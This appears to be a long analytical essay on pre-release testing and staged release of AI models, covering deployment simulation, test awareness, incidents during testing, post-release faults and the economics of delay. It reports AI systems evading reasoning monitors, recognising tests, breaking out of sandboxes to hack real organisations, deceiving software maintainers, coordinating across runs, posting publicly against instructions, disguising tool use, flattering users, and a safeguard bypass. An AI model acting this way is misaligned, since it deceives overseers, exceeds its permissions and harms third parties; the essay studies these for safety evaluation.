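OpenAI's deployment simulation deals with a different weakness, which is that test prompts are unlike real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. They use automatic graders to count known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and an automated audit to look for new kinds. They then use $r(X \to Y)$, the rate of some kind of misbehaviour when new model $X$ replies to messages sent to old model $Y$, as their forecast of $r(X)$, the rate after release.

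They then repeat the same measurements on real traffic after release, which is unusual. Most pre-release tests produce a score that cannot be checked against how the model later behaves.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. But they updated the procedure after OpenAI had released the model, so these were not strictly pre-release forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were backtests.

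OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across all the models. At that error, a fault with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast at about 15 or 7 in 100,000. In 13 cases, some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also gave a prediction. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7, about as often as random guessing would.

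Simulation did less well against the simple assumption that each fault stays as common as it was in the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate, but the data for GPT-5.4 did not support it. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell which they are until the model is in use.

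The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. After they removed the effect of these differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

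The method's best success also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which OpenAI noticed only later. When the researchers ran their audit on a simulation of that release, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the public did. This is only one case, tested in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than about 0.003% of the time, and their audit of real traffic found none.

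An agent that edits files and sends messages is harder to simulate. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. A third model compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code and a record of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

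Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With this data, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the simulation still identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

Deployment simulation can't replace a search for rare disasters. OpenAI says the method only works for behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages, and a fault just below that limit could still appear almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. The study also left out business customers, outside software developers and conversations with attached files. Old conversations are a poor guide to new abilities, because users had no reason to ask an older model for things it could not do.

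### Why a clean result may not carry over

The most familiar problem is incomplete elicitation, where a test fails to bring out everything a model can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier, in September, also succeeded in every run it finished, but its typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A tester who stopped each run after a day would have recorded mostly failures and concluded that the network was safe from this model. AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model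 appears.

The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Both made the test easier. However, AISI thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. In a set of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned, unprompted, that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

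Training can make models recognize tests more often. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of test recognition had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that tests are becoming more misleading, so similar scores for two successive models may hide a decline. That's plausible but hard to check, since the evidence would have to come from the same kind of test.

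A model that recognises a test might behave better or worse than it otherwise would. People usually assume it will behave better, but it might behave worse if it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real and that an attack there harms nobody. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its finding on GPT-6 Astra. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to how the model would behave on the real internet.

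Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to conceal where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Testing windows are short. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, so SecureBio had one week with the versions closest to what the public would use. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI also tested a version of the model before release. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after release. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but companies that had to defend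 their networks did not. More time would help, though each test also takes longer when a model can work on one problem for two days.

Hazards that nobody has listed are the hardest to test for. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra succeeded because a similar attack had already happened and the institute knew to look for it. AISI calls the detection of failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question". OpenAI's audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is one attempt to detect them. The audit found calculator hacking, which suggests that a broad search can find unlisted faults, though so far it has done so only for a fault that was common and fairly harmless.

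### When the test itself does harm

A model can reach outside computer systems during testing, even if the public cannot yet use it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal security test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems because an outside firm's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes both companies' cases as part of standard testing before deployment. A private security tester has also reported unsanctioned actions on the open internet, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

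AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in the institute's own testing. AISI staff ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. One maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

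These rates are poor estimates of what either model would do elsewhere. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. As OpenAI also points out, the agents had no explicit rule about how they could use the internet. Yet some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found them and used what it had left behind. Statistics that assume independent runs, including the 3/n bound, can be inaccurate when agents under test can reach one another.

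The actions took place over four days, from 25 to 28 July. Nobody was watching the runs live, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert only on the last day. AISI stopped everything within about an hour of discovering the actions. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

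These incidents show that longer testing before release carries its own risk, because a powerful model spends more hours running with its safeguards off. Good containment can greatly reduce that risk. AISI is adding live monitoring and finer control over network traffic, and its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. But stricter isolation makes a test less like the conditions a real attacker would work in, and may make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

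## What came to light only after release

Users and outside researchers have repeatedly found properties in released models that the developers' own tests had missed. Some came from the trained model itself, and others from a change to the instructions or settings around it that left its parameters the same. Examining a new model for longer might catch a fault in the model itself, but not the effect of an instruction that the developer adds months later.

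### Early surprises

One early discovery was a better way to ask questions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to school mathematics problems. One of OpenAI's GPT-3 models then solved 40.7% of them, up from 10.4%, with no change to its parameters. Without the extra words, the model usually had to produce the answer at once. A language model chooses each word based on all the words before it, so once it has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps.

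The discovery harmed nobody, but it complicates testing before release. A tester using ordinary prompts would have measured about a quarter of what the model could do, and a test of a dangerous ability could underestimate it by just as much. New tools can also bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. Once a prompting technique is public, the developer can't take it back and can only restrict what the model will help with or withdraw the model.

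The string that made GPT-3 malfunction also affected ChatGPT, which gained a million users within five days of its release. According to the Centre for Future Generations, two researchers found that ChatGPT defined the word "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and answered "128" when asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan". The usual explanation is that these strings were Reddit usernames that had their own entries in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text.

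Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the first public testers on 7 February 2023. In long conversations its replies could become hostile or emotional, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke answers in the wrong tone. On 17 February it limited each session to five questions, which kept most users from encountering the behaviour but did not change the model.

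### Why OpenAI released a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

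Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

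The user trial was badly suited to finding the model's flattery. It measured whether people liked the answers, and training had just rewarded the model for answers that people liked, so the trial could not distinguish being helpful from being agreeable. Another month of the same trial would probably have given the same result, but a day of testing for flattery might have been enough to find the problem.

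OpenAI watched early use and users' comments over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

A very large number of people may have been exposed, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) cites reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people acted on such advice.

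Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It was still working on flattery in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the updated version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI knew about these side effects at release and published them with the update, but they show that correcting one trait can make a model worse in other ways.

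### A habit that spread from model to model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier fault that lasted much longer. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, which did not seem especially alarming. A few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

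ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The cause was a reward that OpenAI had used in training to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

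That did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy setting. When OpenAI tracked the words during training, it found that their use grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which training rewards some playful answers that contain the words, the model then uses the words more often, and developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for further fine-tuning.

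OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but it had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the habit in GPT-5.5. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction, since the habit is harmless.

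The mechanism is less reassuring because, as in the experiments on narrow fine-tuning, a reward meant for one situation changed behaviour in others. About five months passed between OpenAI's first measurement and its published explanation, even though "goblin" is an easy word to count. If a reward had slightly favoured overconfidence instead, users would have had no odd word to notice.

### Changed instructions and settings

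xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, misbehaved several times in 2025. On 14 May it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts and introduced safeguards to stop employees changing them without review.

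On the night of 7 July, a software update accidentally restored old instructions to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI tested individual instructions to find the cause and blamed three of them. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. None of the three mentioned Jews or Nazis, but under them Grok echoed extremist views already present in a conversation.

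A different fault in Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, seems to have come from the model itself. By 11 July, users and independent testers had noticed that it often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, though no official instruction told it to. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's view. xAI also said that when asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt within days, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company was still working on "a fix to the underlying model".

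It is hard to tell whether a fault lies in the instructions or in the model. The instructions that xAI blamed in July might only have made another model rude. An examiner would have had to test the model and the instructions together, in conversations with extremists, and repeat the tests whenever xAI changed either one.

Changing a model's settings can also make it less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that worsened its programming assistant in the spring of 2026. Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected.

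| Change | Time live | What Anthropic's checks had shown | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 34 days | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits | A less intelligent assistant |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 15 days | No problem | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 4 days | No decline in several weeks of testing | Worse code |

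Anthropic had foreseen the loss from lower effort but misjudged how much users would mind. It missed the other two effects. Complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither the company's tests nor its staff could reproduce the problems. Examples from users eventually helped Anthropic find them. When it ran a broader set of tests, one showed that the instruction to be brief caused a 3% drop.

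The effort setting also complicates testing before release. Testers should use the highest setting to find out what a model can do. To see how it usually behaves, they also need to test it with the settings and instructions that the public will get, which can change the week after testing ends.

Outsiders can also find gaps in a model's safeguards. By 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon who had got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The report led to the export-control order that took the model offline until July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight because several weaker models could do the same things, but the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.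 Anthropic had expected users to find some ways round the safeguards, but not this one. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

### How often examinations miss something

In each of these cases, an examination missed something or nobody examined the change properly. The cases can't show how often this happens, because a developer whose model behaves as expected has no reason to publish a post-mortem.

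OpenAI's history with GPT-4o shows how little can be inferred about failure rates even when the number of releases is known. In about a year, the company made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. If the flattering update was one of the five and the only faulty one, the observed failure rate would be 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The other four might also have had unnoticed faults.

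Published cases may be a small fraction of the total. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей*, reported on 1 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their models' behaviour, when the public knew of only a few. It is unclear how many of these involved released models or revealed anything new to the developers. The published cases are also unlikely to be typical, because a chatbot praising Hitler on a social network makes the news within hours, while slightly worse medical advice may never be reported.

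### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI calls its release policy iterative deployment. The company releases a series of gradually more capable models, studies how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on the company's expectation that progress will be continuous, with each system somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one, and society has time to adapt, so release "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to expect a sudden leap from AI that solves toy problems to AI that transforms the world. If that were right, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2.

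OpenAI repeated the argument in July 2026, after limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the model. When it replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, so it restored limited access.

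GPT-4o is a good example of what the policy can achieve. Within about two days, public use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could restore the old version because it hosted the model. The July example gives weaker support for releasing models to the public, because the company's own staff found the problems under monitoring. It also raises a doubt about whether progress is continuous, since earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction and so gave little warning of how a more persistent model would behave.

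### When correction within days is not enough

A rough formula shows what determines the harm done before a correction. Suppose people use a model $u$ times a day, a fault appears in a share $r$ of uses, and each case does harm $h$. If the developer takes $t_1$ days to notice the fault and another $t_2$ days to correct it, the total harm is

$$H = r\,u\,h\,(t_1 + t_2).$$

With 100 million uses a day, a fault that appears once in a million uses and lasts five days will occur about 500 times. Gradual release reduces $u$, and hosting reduces $t_2$. But a rare fault takes longer to appear when fewer people use the model. A trial with 100,000 uses a day would take ten days on average to produce one case of this fault.

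If the developer has released open weights, it can correct its own copy, but $t_2$ has no limit for everyone else's copies. If the flattering GPT-4o had been an open model, anyone who preferred it could still be running it. Changing the system prompt would not help, because whoever runs the model can write their own. The developer also can't see most conversations, so it may take longer to notice a fault. But outside researchers can study open models more closely than hosted ones, as they did with subliminal learning.

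Even a model that never leaves the company can have effects that the company cannot reverse. During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model publicly posted a faster method for training a small language model, although it had been told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries cite it. The post was harmless, but a model could publish a working cyberattack in the same way.

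For severe harms, $h$ is so large that even one case may be unacceptable, however quickly the developer responds. Wide use can reveal such a fault only after it has put someone at risk. OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, and suggests it might test those models in secure settings or give them only to trusted users. This moves the policy towards the staged releases that some advocates of caution want. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled.

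Some critics also doubt that monitoring will keep up. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company for pausing its long-running model and publishing what went wrong, but he rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term plan. He expects models that will evade restrictions to finish a task to get better at evading the monitors too. If a developer keeps correcting the failures it detects, the remaining failures may be ones it can't detect.

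Slow harms pose a different problem, because $t_1$ may be very long. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was extreme. A slightly flattering model might please them for years while making them more dependent on it or worse at judging their own ideas, and the developer, seeing good ratings, would think all was well. Some harms from approved drugs have also taken years to notice. Still, a laboratory test might not catch such harms any sooner. OpenAI says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown a lot within a year and had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Only real use could have revealed that growth.

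Gradual release could help detect slow harms if a developer chose at random which users got a new model first and compared them with the others over many months. But the comparison would end once everyone had the new model, and a developer that releases a major update every few months would rarely wait long enough.

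## What holding back a release gains and costs

A developer that holds back a model gains time to find and fix its faults before the public uses it. Meanwhile, users go without its benefits, and rivals may catch up. Economists have modelled this trade-off, and several developers have faced it since 2019.

### Why developers test less than society would want

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) imagine one company that sells an algorithm to $N$ households. The company first decides how novel to make it. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects on other people are harder to predict.

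Let $u$ be the total benefit to users, and let $\phi^2$ be the loss that the side effects turn out to cause each person. Before anyone has used the algorithm, people know only the average loss to expect, $\sigma^2$. (The paper also multiplies every term by the square of the number of users, which makes no difference here.) The company charges users the full value of the product, so it collects all of $u$, but it suffers the side effects only as one person among $N+1$. It therefore gains from releasing the algorithm untested whenever

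$$u > \sigma^2, \qquad\text{while society gains only if}\qquad u > (N+1)\,\sigma^2 .$$

The company could instead try the algorithm on a very small group and then decide. For society, testing first is worth

$$E\bigl[\max\bigl(u-(N+1)\phi^2,\;0\bigr)\bigr],$$

because anyone who has seen a bad result can cancel the release and lose nothing more.

Suppose that there are 99 households and that the company's revenue from releasing its algorithm, $u$, is 100. There is a 90% chance of no side effects and a 10% chance that each of the 100 people, including the company, loses 40. The expected loss is then 4 per person, or 400 in total. The company releases the algorithm at once because it expects to gain 100 and lose 4. Society would be better off if the company tested first and released only if it found no harm, which has an expected value of 90. But if the company tested and found the harm, it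 would still release, because its own loss of 40 is less than its revenue of 100. The total loss would be 4,000.

In this model, a company does hold back the worst algorithms because it also suffers their side effects. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that this restraint disappears when a product harms its users by exploiting their weaknesses, since the developer isn't taken in by the product. GPT-4o's flattery resembles this case. Users rated the flattering answers well, so their ratings would have given OpenAI no reason to hesitate.

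### Why approval alone falls short

A regulator could block the bad release in the example by requiring a test and approving only algorithms whose benefits exceed their total harm. But the company still chooses how novel to make the algorithm before anyone tests it. It collects the whole benefit of an approved product and bears little of any harm the regulator tolerates, so it chooses more novelty than society would want. For AI, an approval system could therefore stop a dangerous finished model and still leave companies too eager to train risky ones.

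Making the company pay for the harm it causes corrects both decisions, provided it can afford to pay. In the example, the company would expect to pay 396 in compensation and lose 4 itself, far more than 100, so it would test. But companies can go bankrupt, and if compensation can't exceed revenue, the expected bill falls to 10 and the company releases the algorithm untested.

Even limited liability leads a company to withdraw a product once a test has revealed the harm, because the company would lose all its revenue to compensation and suffer the side effects as well. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend combining compulsory testing with liability, without requiring a regulator's permission to release. The remaining waste comes from testing products so safe that society would gain by releasing them immediately.

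Dario Amodei reached a similar position on liability in November 2026. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting regulation in addition to existing liability rules because neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees.

The model also implies that a society which tests carefully and withdraws bad products may want more novel algorithms than an unregulated company would develop, because it can cancel the ones that turn out badly.

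All this assumes that a tiny trial reveals the side effects perfectly and that withdrawing the product ends the harm. Neither assumption is safe for language models, since a rare fault can go undetected in 100,000 tests and nobody can recall open weights. The theoretical model also includes only one company. It explains why developers are likely to test too little, but it can't be used to work out how long to delay a particular release.

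*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2023) models harm that people cannot fully reverse. A new technology spreads through many industries and may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Because people learn about the danger over time, the best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as they become more confident that it is safe. If the potential damage rises with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

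### A simple rule for waiting

Suppose that a model has a severe defect with probability $p$, that waiting would find it with probability $q$, and that a share $s$ of the resulting harm could not be undone after release. Measure the size of the harm, $H$, in months of the model's benefit. Waiting for $T$ months then pays if

$$p\,q\,s\,H > T .$$

| Situation | Chance of defect | Chance of finding it | Share not undone | Harm, in months of benefit | Longest wait that pays |
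|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 50% | 80% | 100 | 0.8 months |
| Weaker tests | 2% | 10% | 80% | 100 | 0.16 months |
| Mostly reversible harm | 2% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 0.2 months |
| Much larger harm | 2% | 50% | 80% | 1,000 | 8 months |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any real model. The rule is still useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two people agree about the chance of a defect and the quality of the tests, one can still arrive at 24 days and the other at eight months because they disagree about how bad the defect would be.

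The last column gives the break-even point, which is longer than the best wait. Testers usually find the easy faults first. If they find half of the remaining defects each month, the chance of success after $T$ months is $1-2^{-T}$, and the net gain from waiting is greatest at

$$T = \log_2(p\,s\,H\ln 2).$$

That is only four or five days if the harm equals 100 months of benefit, and about three and a half months if it equals 1,000 months.

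If people can already use the previous model, delaying a release deprives them only of the new model's improvements. When those improvements are small, preventing a given harm justifies many more months of delay. However, finding a defect helps only if the developer can repair it or is willing to abandon the model.

### Rivals that do not wait

The biggest factor the rule leaves out is competition. If a rival has probability $r$ of releasing a model with the same defect during the wait, the expected gain shrinks to $p\,q\,s\,H(1-r)$. In the starting case, a 50% chance of such a release cuts the longest worthwhile wait from 24 days to 12.

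The benefit of holding back a release depends partly on whether competitors' models are likely to have the same problem. If a bad disposition comes from one company's faulty reward, as ChatGPT's fondness for goblins did, it probably won't appear in another company's model, so the developer can prevent the harm by fixing the defect before release. But any sufficiently advanced model is likely to be able to break into computers, so a company that holds its model back can postpone that danger only until a competitor catches up.

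A developer that holds back a release may not have long before its rivals catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a cautious company can also change what its rivals do. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this influence is greatest for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

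Mowshowitz doubts that this is a worthwhile trade-off, because Anthropic draws others into the race for capability as well as the race for safety. The record so far partly supports both views. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not fully delivered it, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei considers a complete pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that companies can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts about competition. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. America's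 lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without America losing to China. Their main disagreement is therefore about how hard the safety problem is, since a lead of a few months is worth much more if the problem takes months to solve than if it takes a decade.

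### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied possible misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. It released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

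By then, two master's students at Brown University had trained and published a copy of similar size, using roughly $50,000 of computing. The delay could not have kept the ability from a determined group for the full nine months.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and each smaller version gave it some evidence about misuse before it released the next. The lack of harm doesn't show whether the delay was necessary, because the record would look much the same if the delay had prevented harm. Even so, people often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm now that it looks harmless.

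### Claude Mythos and the June suspension

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a more concrete reason: the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bau (2026), in *Dario's weird race to the top*, praised the company for noticing a danger it had been watching for and pausing when it stood to make a great deal of money. He predicted that investors and the national security establishment would press it to end the pause quickly.

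According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though this is the company's own estimate.

During the pause, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. This is a good use of a delay even if rivals soon catch up, because the repairs will still be in place when the next capable model arrives. Less benefit was also lost than in a complete hold, since the people with the most urgent use for the model could use it.

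The government, not Anthropic, imposed the next interruption. Its export-control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June, and it lifted the order on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI 173 AI Pauses* describes the dispute over the Amazon researchers' report on getting past Fable's safeguards, which had prompted the order. Officials called Amodei and later complained that he had not taken the problem seriously enough, because he tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei was right. The supposed breach was a request for Fable to fix some code, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily identify the weaknesses it found.

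Anthropic also made this argument in its defence, but Mowshowitz often criticises the company. If he is right, the suspension prevented very little harm. In the waiting rule, we should count only the harm a model adds to what people could already do with other models, and here that was apparently close to zero. Anthropic could probably have built its new filter without withdrawing both models from everyone for nearly three weeks.

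### OpenAI's restricted and shelved models

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity but released it in September with restrictions. Its classifiers are meant to block dangerous security requests while allowing other work. This avoids most of the drawbacks of waiting, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can still get it. But the public's safety then depends on the classifiers, and the restrictions must also cover what the model does without being asked.

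OpenAI was less willing to rely on safeguards for GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports that OpenAI explained the decision again in a document of 18 November, where it said it had needed more time to meet its safety criteria and also mentioned pauses in internal training.

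By then OpenAI had released successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Both became available for professional use and for building into other products on 17 November, seven weeks after the halt. A version of Sol for everyday conversation began to reach ChatGPT users on 23 November. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra in those seven weeks, so they missed only the improvement from one model to the next.

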